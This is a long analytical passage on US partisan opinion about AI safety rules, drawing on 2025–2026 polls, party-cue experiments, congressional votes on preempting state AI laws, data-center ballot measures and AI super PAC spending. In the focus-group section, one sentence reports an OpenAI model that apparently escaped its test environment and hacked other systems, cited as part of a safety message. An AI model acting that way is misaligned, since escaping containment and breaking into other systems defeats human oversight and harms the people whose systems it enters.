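Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the center, has argued that voters sort along party lines after their leaders polarize. He called the relative lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking" and said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". The 65-point gap is still very large by any other standard. But many voters had evidently not decided what their party's position was, since 22 percent of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, more than three times the share who said so about immigration.

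The table arranges the main results by what people were judging.

| Judgment about | Question | Date (2026) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Expects a negative effect on the country (Annenberg) | June–July | 36 | 41 | 5 |
| AI itself | More concerned than excited (AI Policy Institute) | June | 52 | 61 | 9 |
| AI itself | Calls the risks very serious (YouGov) | September | 29 | 53 | 24 |
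| Rules | Supports required tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | June | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Rules | Puts the public interest before innovation (Balara) | May | 77 | 83 | 6 |
| Rules | Wants more regulation (Navigator Research) | October | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Rules | Supports stricter regulation (商傳媒) | October | 61 | 80 | 19 |
| Rules and the government | Says the government has done too little (Annenberg) | June–July | 58 | 80 | 22 |
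| The president | Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | September | 18 | 86 | 68 |

An obvious way for a politician to divide voters over AI rules would be to turn the question into one about Trump. Up to October 2026, Republicans in these polls still answered the question about AI rules differently from the one about Trump.

### Cooperation with other countries

Voters agreed less when a commitment involved foreign governments. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, they split almost evenly over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (51 percent) or act independently (49 percent). Balara reports that about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. None of the questions about domestic rules had party majorities on opposite sides.

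This division may have more to do with foreign policy than with AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Democrats and only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Democrats trusted the EU more than they trusted their own country. Few respondents are likely to have known much about European AI law, so the answers probably reflect their views of the EU and of Trump.

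Voters of both parties were wary of China, but Republicans cared more about the United States leading in AI. In the same survey, 81 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

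Rivalry with China can weaken support for caution. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A Politico poll that month asked about slowing down and possibly falling behind other countries. Respondents were split, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

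Mentioning China doesn't always have that effect. In an April poll by Change Research, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even after being told that it might make the United States lose its lead over China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Both polls presented the loss as only a possibility. Their results may differ because this poll was about rules and the other was about speed. It is easier to imagine that rules would do little harm to American companies than that slowing down would.

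The University of Maryland survey of July and August 2025 found no party division over a treaty to ban *lethal autonomous weapons*, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. The treaty would also create an international agency to enforce the ban. The Program for Public Consultation reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans supported the treaty, even though the US government opposed such a ban and was developing weapons of this kind.

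Respondents received the same kind of briefing on the treaty as on mandatory testing, with arguments that experts on each side had reviewed. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies who kept such weapons could gain an advantage. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favor convincing.

The Maryland and Fox surveys differ in several ways that could each explain part of the contrast:

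- Fox asked about a general approach to the world, on which the parties have well-known positions. The treaty had a specific aim, and a voter can dislike international bodies and still want to ban autonomous weapons.
- Without a briefing, people who know little about a subject may fall back on what their party usually thinks. The Maryland respondents had other information to use.
- Fox's two options pitted cooperation against independence, and nearly everyone picked one. The Maryland respondents judged a single proposal, and it is easier for both parties' voters to approve of a proposal when approving does not mean giving up something else.
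- Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file. The Maryland researchers used people who had signed up for online panels, who may be more willing to read a long briefing and change their minds.

The two surveys were also nine months apart, so opinion could have changed in between.

A question in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll falls between the two designs. Respondents read one short argument for shared safety standards with other countries and one against, which included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55 percent among Democrats and 49 percent among Republicans. The 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, but it is clearly smaller than the gap Fox found a month earlier. So a concrete proposal with a few lines of argument may be enough to narrow the division without a full briefing.

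It did not make the proposal popular, though. Among the same respondents, 72 percent of each party supported required tests at home. Support for international standards was 17 points lower among Democrats and 23 points lower among Republicans. A president who refuses to sign an international agreement on AI therefore defies less public opinion in both parties than one who abolishes tests at home.

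To measure the briefing's effect, researchers would have to ask two random groups the same question about a treaty and brief only one. Even then, they could not predict how voters would react to a real treaty, because voters would hear arguments on both sides, as in the Maryland survey, but mostly from politicians whose party they already knew.

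## Experiments: whether party leaders change voters' views

The surveys don't show whether Trump changed any voters' views on AI, but an experiment can isolate the effect of a leader's position. Researchers randomly divide people into groups and ask everyone the same question about a policy, but tell only some groups where a party or its leader stands. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, apart from this cue. If 60 percent of the people who got the cue support the policy and 50 percent of the rest do, the cue raised support by 10 percentage points, give or take sampling error.

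Political scientists have run many of these experiments on other subjects, but very few on AI.

### Following Trump in both directions

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may be following him, or may agree because both are conservative. Trump gave researchers a rare chance to distinguish these explanations, because during his campaign he took both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some respondents about his liberal statements and others about his conservative ones. A control group answered the same questions without hearing about him. In an example from BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, people were told that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and then gave their own view.

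Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. So were self-described conservatives, although conservative principles should have led them to resist the liberal positions. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideology does. If that applies to AI, Trump could lead many Republicans to support safety rules or to oppose them.

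Political scientists writing for LSE (2019) found that people tend to side with their party, whatever it decides, on policies they have trouble placing as liberal or conservative, such as the balance between sales and income taxes. People need less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits. In 2025 a reporting duty for AI developers was much more like the tax question, because few voters could have said whether it was a liberal or a conservative idea, and many were unsure what they thought of AI rules.

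### When a party label opens a gap

Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, asked roughly 2,000 Americans nine foreign policy questions in 2012. For each question, one group read only a short description of the policy. Three other groups also read that experts supported a particular view. These three versions differed only in whether they described the experts as Democrats, as Republicans or without naming a party.

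Three of the policies illustrate the range of results:

- making more use of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) system for settling disputes, on which 69 percent of the control group had no opinion;
- continuing not to retaliate against China over its currency, which most people in both parties opposed;
- limiting greenhouse gases through "cap and trade", in which companies trade a fixed number of emission permits, a policy that already divided the parties.

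The table gives the percentage who agreed with the experts, calculated by adding the study's estimated shifts to the control group's answers.

| Policy | Respondents | No endorsement | Experts of no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Democrats | 19 | 35 | 39 | 23 |
| WTO | Republicans | 13 | 36 | 36 | 47 |
| Chinese currency | Democrats | 13 | 36 | 29 | 25 |
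| Chinese currency | Republicans | 8 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Cap and trade | Democrats | 58 | 59 | 58 | 47 |
| Cap and trade | Republicans | 18 | 18 | 18 | 29 |

Every version of the message on the Chinese currency persuaded members of both parties, so the information mattered more than the label. On cap and trade, only the Republican experts made a difference, winning over 11 percent of Republicans and putting off the same share of Democrats.

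Guisinger and Saunders compare this with an earlier experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) on oil drilling and immigration. In that experiment, respondents followed the stronger argument when the parties were close together on the issue, and their own party when the parties were far apart.

The WTO question is probably the closest to AI policy, because so few people had a view on it. Without an endorsement, Democrats and Republicans were 6 points apart. An endorsement from experts of no stated party raised support in both parties and left them 1 point apart. When the same endorsement came from Republican experts, the gap was 24 points. Each group had only about 235 Democrats and 185 Republicans, but a 24-point gap is still much too large to be sampling error. But a party label doesn't always have this effect. Democratic experts persuaded both parties about equally on the WTO,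 as Republican experts did on the currency.

Guisinger and Saunders warn that messages from partisans deepen the division on issues that are already polarized. But in their own cap and trade result, the Republican endorsement cut the gap between the parties from 40 points to 18 and left total support almost unchanged. Leaders can apparently reduce a division by endorsing a policy their own voters dislike, although the policy may lose some support from the other side.

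All nine messages argued for the experts' view, whereas a president who drops a safety commitment usually argues against it. Ma and Miles (2025) tested a closer case. In two experiments, they randomly varied which party supported a hypothetical free trade agreement and which opposed it. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. In 2024, Republican voters could have heard both that their party opposed EO 14110 and that Democrats supported it.

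Trade also changed as an issue after a leader took it up. In a 2012 experiment, experts from either party could still change the minds of the other party's voters about the Chinese currency. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2021) reports an experiment from 2017, conducted before and after Trump traveled to China. By then, messages about trade were less persuasive across party lines, and Trump's followers reacted strongly to cues from him. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Guisinger also argues that voters who take their trade views from their party are unlikely to punish a president for his trade policy. Following their party could likewise keep voters from punishing a president who abandons an AI commitment.

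### Experiments on AI itself

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear that Trump, or either party, supported or opposed a particular AI safety rule. Researchers have instead tested arguments about AI, compared the people who make them, or looked for links between party and opinion.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* comes closest to testing whether it matters to voters who delivers a message. Voters in its survey agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three statements said different things, so voters may have preferred the Pope's argument to Andreessen's without caring who made it.

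Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people used a dial to react to messages as they listened. The research firm found that one argument for safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and these had no randomly chosen control group. The results suggest that one argument can appeal to both sides, but they don't show whether it still would if a Republican leader opposed it.

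The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* likewise compared what campaigners could say about AI's dangers, not which politicians should say it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries that randomized features of AI regulation to find out which designs people preferred. In a separate analysis, political ideology was not clearly related to whether people wanted AI regulated. This suggests party leaders would start with a largely undivided public. However, the analysis combines all seven countries, so the average could hide a division found only in the United States.

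Two other surveys found more division, but neither can tell whether leaders caused it:

- *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than others to favor four kinds of moderation of AI systems. The paper takes this as a sign that people follow their party's leaders. They could equally have chosen a party that already shared their values.
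- In a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with political preferences. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports their conclusion that politicians could easily exploit the differences. That is a forecast, since the survey did not test any politician's message.

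Two more experiments are planned but have no results yet. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered plan for 600 to 800 participants, will test whether people react differently to technological change when they think about their economic or their cultural identity. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, from Cornell University, has a planned sample of 1,500.

The missing experiment would be easy to run and would need only a modest sample. Suppose 72 percent of Republicans support required tests before release, as they did in June 2026, and hearing that Trump opposes the tests would cut that to 62 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, a pollster would need about 340 Republicans who are told of his opposition and 340 who are not. That total is roughly twice the number of Republicans in a typical AI Policy Institute poll.

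Until someone runs such an experiment on AI, studies of other issues are the best guide. They suggest that many Republicans would follow a clear signal from Trump on AI because the subject is unfamiliar, and that they might follow him toward regulation too. They also suggest that experts without a party label can still persuade both sides, but might lose that ability if the parties divide on AI.

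### Sorting as a later stage of the retreat

Step 5 of the argument about the retreat ranks elites as a greater threat than partisan sorting. The experiments support the objection that the two are stages of one process rather than separate threats.

If a president drops a commitment while his voters have no strong view of it, those who hear about his decision may gradually come to agree with him, and some of the other party's voters may come to support the commitment because he dropped it. Opposition to the commitment could then become part of what his party stands for. A later president from that party who wanted to restore it would have to go against his own voters.

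Required tests had the support of 72 percent of each party. If Trump came out clearly against them, and his cue had the same effect as the Republican endorsement of cap and trade but in reverse, Republican support would fall to 61 percent and Democratic support would rise to 83 percent. That would open a 22-point gap between the parties, while total support would stay about the same.

The commitment could still become less secure, even though national polls would continue to show majority support. A Democratic president might restore the tests and a Republican might cancel them again, as happened with the order about union membership, which changed each time the presidency changed parties from 1992 to 2009.

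*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, a follow-up to Barber and Pope's work, found that people who care a great deal about an issue resist cues that go against their side's usual ideology but respond more quickly to cues that agree with it. This might make returning to AI safety commitments harder than retreating from them. Many Republicans dislike regulation in general but still make an exception for AI. If they came to see AI rules as ordinary business regulation, those who cared most about AI would quickly follow a leader away from the rules but be slow to follow him back.

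Legislators may also be sorting by party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states around the start of 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Members of both parties could cooperate at first because AI had no established party cues and did not clearly fit into existing disputes. Supporters could present a bill as part of a less contentious policy area and call on academics whom both parties trusted.

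Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organized, as AI became tied to issues that each party already considered its own, and as proposals moved from gathering information to stricter rules. Only about 2 percent of the legislators surveyed responded, so the case studies are the stronger evidence. They also show that an issue can become partisan without a cue from a president.

A few shifts among voters fit the idea that leaders cause sorting. Republican opposition to Biden's order may have grown between 2023 and 2024, after Trump promised to cancel it. Between 2024 and 2026, the party whose voters had more confidence in AI regulation also changed. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring some Republicans. But voters may simply trust a government more when their own party runs it.

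If this account is right, elites deserve more blame than they get in step 5, because they would be responsible for part of the damage that sorting later causes. Campaigners would therefore have good reason to seek endorsements from Republican leaders before the public divides, and to be wary of arguments that only Democrats make.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

Skeptics can point out that people in an experiment are sure to notice the party cue, while in ordinary life they may miss it or hear it along with much else. Poliscidata summarizes experiments on 12,177 Americans that used party cues as they appear in real news stories. The effects on opinion were mostly modest, and smaller than in many earlier experiments with simpler, artificial cues.

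Trump's position on AI has reached only some Republicans. In September 2026, 42 percent of them thought he put innovation before safety. If learning a leader's position moves people's views by 11 points, but only 42 percent learn it, the average shift is less than 5 points. Most 2026 polls could not have detected a change that small. The lack of obvious partisan sorting since the retreat could therefore mean either that Trump's position has little influence on Republicans who know it, or that it has a strong influence but many Republicans missed it.

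Cues also have less effect when people already have firm views. In 2013, when the United States seemed about to launch airstrikes on Syria, Guisinger and Saunders repeated their question about military intervention there, and no version of the message had a measurable effect. Years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan had probably made both parties' voters hard to persuade. Opinions on AI policy have mostly been much weaker, though losing a job to AI could harden them.

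A leader's signal may influence voters less if the party's own leaders disagree. Hawley has argued for strict rules, Republicans in Congress have split over AI, and Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) mentions that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, opposes the administration's approach. A Republican voter can therefore favor regulation and still agree with a prominent member of the party. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. A leader could therefore still define the party's position later.

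In one partial test outside the laboratory, a cue from the White House had not won majority support among Trump voters. In 2025 the White House signaled support for blocking state AI laws, and a leaked draft order told federal agencies to challenge them. Trump voters still opposed such a block by 43 to 25 percent, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*. They either had not heard the White House's position or disagreed with it.

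A party's reasons for taking a position can also weaken its influence on voters. In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party significantly less after learning that lobbyists and campaign donors had shaped its position. Trump's critics could argue that the investors who supported his campaign shaped his AI policy. This argument would probably work best on voters who did not already know about the donors and who trusted whoever told them.

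It is less clear how long these effects last. Barber and Pope, like Guisinger and Saunders, gave people a cue and recorded their answers right away, so the effect could have faded within a week. But real leaders repeat their positions for years, so a single cue may understate their influence. Giving an opinion on a hypothetical trade agreement also has no consequences for the respondent, while a real AI rule might affect someone's job or electricity bill.

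Even if the experiments found a lasting change in opinion, they would show only that leaders can change voters' views. They do not test whether divided voters then stop a government from keeping or restoring a commitment. A president might go against his supporters because he thinks they will again adopt his position, or because few of them choose candidates based on AI policy.

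## Votes in Congress and at elections: when agreement among voters counted

Even if leaders can change voters' views, voters might still be able to stop a leader. Trump could make the three decisions of 2025 without a vote by anyone else. One explanation of the retreat is that it went ahead where he could act alone and stalled where legislators had to vote, and that it did him no political harm because few people choose candidates based on AI policy. Votes in Congress and the 2026 elections can be used to test both parts of this explanation.

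### The law that never protected the institute

In 2024, members of both parties tried to write the US AI Safety Institute into law. A Senate bill from April would have established it under its existing name. A House bill from September would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes as the same institute renamed. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the House bill, so politicians in both parties were willing to drop the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick did.

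The House science committee approved the bill on September 11. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all endorsed it, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), so opposition from the leading AI companies can't explain its later failure. After Trump won the election, supporters hoped to attach a version to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republicans were the most optimistic about its chances, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported. Congress passed the defense bill in December. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several of its provisions but called it incomplete in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Neither of the two bills on the institute became law, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists both as defunct (*AI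 Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* and *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*).

A law requiring the AI Safety Institute to report on its work might have made it harder for the White House to stop the center from publishing in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* compares the two bills' provisions, including those on reporting.

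Legislators could leave the institute unprotected without voting against it, since a bill can fail without a vote. Voters weren't demanding a law either. In January 2025, more than a third of Republicans had no opinion on whether Congress should authorize the institute.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Lawyers call it *preemption* when federal law overrides state law. States can make AI safety commitments too, so the ban would have extended the retreat beyond the federal government. Large technology companies had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

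On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, offered the amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Republicans had several reasons to object:

- Some senators thought their own states already had valuable AI rules, Axios (2025) reported. They also disliked the risk to popular federal grants for internet access.
- Blackburn said the ban could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", as Tech Policy Press quotes her.
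- Many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators opposed it, according to PBS News. They would have lost the power to make or enforce such laws.

One of those governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary. She called the result a "monumental win" for Republican governors and for Trump's own budget bill, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Republicans could oppose the ban without admitting they opposed the president.

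The state laws were much less secure than the 99–1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them could have removed the ban by voting with the Democrats. Inside Privacy reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the ban, had reached a compromise with Blackburn to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. Cruz said that Trump considered the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had not backed out. After she did, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. If he was right about the votes, a five-year ban failed because one senator changed her mind. The only senator who voted to keep the ban, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the whole budget bill, so his vote may have had little to do with AI.

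The vote may also have been about federalism. Republicans have often defended state powers against Washington, and this ban would have taken power from the states without replacing their rules with federal ones. If so, public opinion on AI was irrelevant, and Republican senators might have rejected a similar ban on state rules about cars or insurance.

Blackburn's own statement doesn't quite fit this account. She said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and privacy that would override state laws, so she was evidently willing to override the states once federal law protected the same people. Her concern was for children and artists, and she did not mention tests for dangerous models.

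### A second defeat and an executive order

Trump kept pressing Congress for a ban on state AI laws, and in December 2025 his allies tried to add one to that year's defense bill. Belanger (2025) reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* that they failed again because other Republicans objected. Those Republicans joined critics who wanted states free to respond quickly to new risks. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said supporters were "looking at other places" to pass the ban.

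Later that month, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not require a vote in Congress, but it could not repeal state laws, so it gave him much less than a statute would have.

In 2026 the main proposals in Congress combined preemption of state laws with new federal duties for AI developers. A June draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety plans that covered catastrophic risks. A stricter draft that senators were working on in September would have given AI companies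 a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also have overridden state laws.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to pass. Trump had just called the danger a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves.

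Other Republicans wanted to go further. Josh Hawley and a Democrat were sponsoring a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined another Democrat on a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft the first rules. John Thune, who led the Senate Republicans, was negotiating his own bill with a Democrat and didn't know whether it would advance. At the end of the month, the only plausible action before the elections seemed to be a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

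### Local officials

Most elected officials in the United States hold state or local office. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Thinks AI should be regulated | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republican officials | 43 | 68 |
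| Democratic officials | 75 | 84 |
| All officials | 56 | 74 |

The 32-point partisan gap among officials in 2022 was wider than any gap later polls found among voters on how much regulation they wanted. This fits Fiorina's claim that the political class divides before the public does. But the gap halved within a year, mostly because more Republican officials came to support regulation, so elite division can evidently shrink before voters adopt it.

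The second survey ended about six months before Trump promised to cancel EO 14110, so it can't show whether Republican officials later followed him. Opposition in 2025 to the ban on state AI laws suggests that many Republicans in state government did not, but Hatz and colleagues surveyed only local officials.

In the two surveys combined, 52 percent of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. By 2026, many local governments were making decisions about data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems.

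### Forty of 41 local contests

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side favoring limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that favored them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Because the side favoring limits won with both yes and no votes, a general habit of voting one way on ballot measures can't explain the results. Six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centers.

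Seventeen of the approved measures were full or partial bans, which makes this the clearest case of public opinion constraining part of the AI industry. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

But the 41 contests were not a representative sample of the country. Twenty-one were in Ohio, and measures about data centers are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting one. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

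None of the 41 measures dealt with testing AI models or with the dangers of the models themselves. Grove City, Ohio, for example, will require voters' approval for any development that covers over 50 acres or needs a lot of power or water, whether or not it involves AI, Bonatesta reported. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June after residents complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates, Governing reported. Nobody formally campaigned against that ban.

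Local grievances could therefore account for most of the votes, as they might for a warehouse or a landfill. Persily thought that broader anxiety about AI also affected how people saw data centers. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, people called them "soulless" and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to expand surveillance. But a town that bans a data center over any of these worries has not asked the federal government to test whether AI models can help make weapons.

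### One percent

Buchanan also asked voters after the election what had driven their choice. Mills reported that he told a Newsweek event AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

In September, 71 percent of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). A voter can hold that preference and still choose a candidate because of health care, so the 1 percent figure is a much better measure of salience.

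Some reporters gave AI a larger role. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers "helped fuel" Democratic victories. PBS News (2026) reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, had taken hard lines against data centers.

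This is hard to separate from the Democrats' success almost everywhere else. They won control of Congress and had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by November 5. If 1 percent of voters based their vote on AI and four out of five of them voted Democratic, that would have added 0.6 points to the Democrats' lead. A Quinnipiac University poll five weeks before the election put that lead at 12 points in the race for the House.

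The 1 percent could still be too low, because a voter who blamed a data center for a higher electricity bill might have told Buchanan's pollsters that the cost of living drove their vote. Politicians also seem to have thought the subject mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached; Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who pointed out the shift, took it as a sign of public pressure but had not seen either man's private polls.

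### Which party voters trust on AI

Partisan sorting would be more likely if voters had already decided that AI safety belonged to one party. Polls disagree about how far that has happened. In its September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 42 percent of voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29 percent thought Republicans would. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave Democrats a "significant advantage" that month. But in April the Democrats' lead was only 51 to 46 percent, within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). Navigator Research had found Republicans 2 points ahead.

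The two polls worded the question differently and offered different answers. Nearly everyone in the April poll picked a party, but 29 percent in the Quinnipiac poll named neither. Of all respondents, 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference and 16 percent had no opinion. The 29 percent was the highest share for any of the seven issues in the Quinnipiac poll, compared with 9 percent on immigration.

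Democrats may also have gained on AI between April and September simply because voters had turned against Republicans. In September, Democrats led on all seven issues, even though 69 percent of voters disapproved of the Democrats in Congress. Their 13-point lead on AI matched their lead on the cost of living, and only their lead on health care was larger.

I don't read this as proof that voters see AI as a Democratic issue, because so many have no party in mind. But a party with a lead on an issue has a reason to campaign on it, and campaigning supplies the party cues that were mostly missing in 2025. The lead could therefore encourage Democratic politicians to support AI safety rules and make Republican voters more suspicious of those rules.

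### Campaign money

Two rival networks of *super PACs*, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, tried to influence who would write AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz, the investors who had backed Trump in 2024, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, backed by Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans.

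AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million on the race. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted safety rules.

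In the general election the networks mostly avoided close races, which had received only 5 percent of their direct spending when Sledge counted. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put AI spending in support of Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan put it at $4.8 million.

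A bad year for Republicans explains the results of the closest races at least as well as voters punishing candidates for taking the AI industry's money. Most Republicans backed by either network lost those races, including some backed by the side that wanted more regulation. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 in the primary to help Rhett Marques, who then lost to a Democrat. The well-known tally in which the industry's side lost nine of twelve competitive races also includes cryptocurrency money, which made up most of the spending.

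Campaign money can still buy influence without changing an election's result. White argues that super PACs give to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. If so, defeats in South Carolina and elsewhere are weak evidence of how much attention donors will get from the legislators who won. The investors' role in Trump's 2024 campaign also depended more on access to the candidate than on whether their money won him votes.

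### Does the explanation hold?

The table lists the main attempts to weaken, protect or create AI safety commitments.

| Attempt | Who had to approve it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Put the AI Safety Institute into law (2024) | Both chambers of Congress | No law |
| Revoke EO 14110, refuse to sign in Paris, rename the institute (January–June 2025) | The administration alone | All three went ahead |
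| Ban state AI laws in the budget bill (May 2025) | The House | Passed with the rest of the bill |
| Keep that ban in the bill (July 2025) | The Senate | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| Ban state AI laws in the defense bill (December 2025) | Both chambers | Left out |
| Challenge state AI laws by executive order (December 2025) | The administration alone | Signed, with less force than a statute |
| Pass federal rules for the most powerful models (2026) | Both chambers | No bill close to passing by September |

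The evidence mostly supports the first half of the explanation. The president got his way when he could act alone, and Congress twice refused him a ban on state AI laws. The exception is May 2025, when the House passed the ban as part of a budget that members had to accept or reject as a whole. Senators voted on the ban separately. A legislator can defend a vote for a budget full of tax cuts more easily than a separate vote to stop states from protecting children. Requiring a vote therefore protects a commitment better when the vote is on that issue alone.

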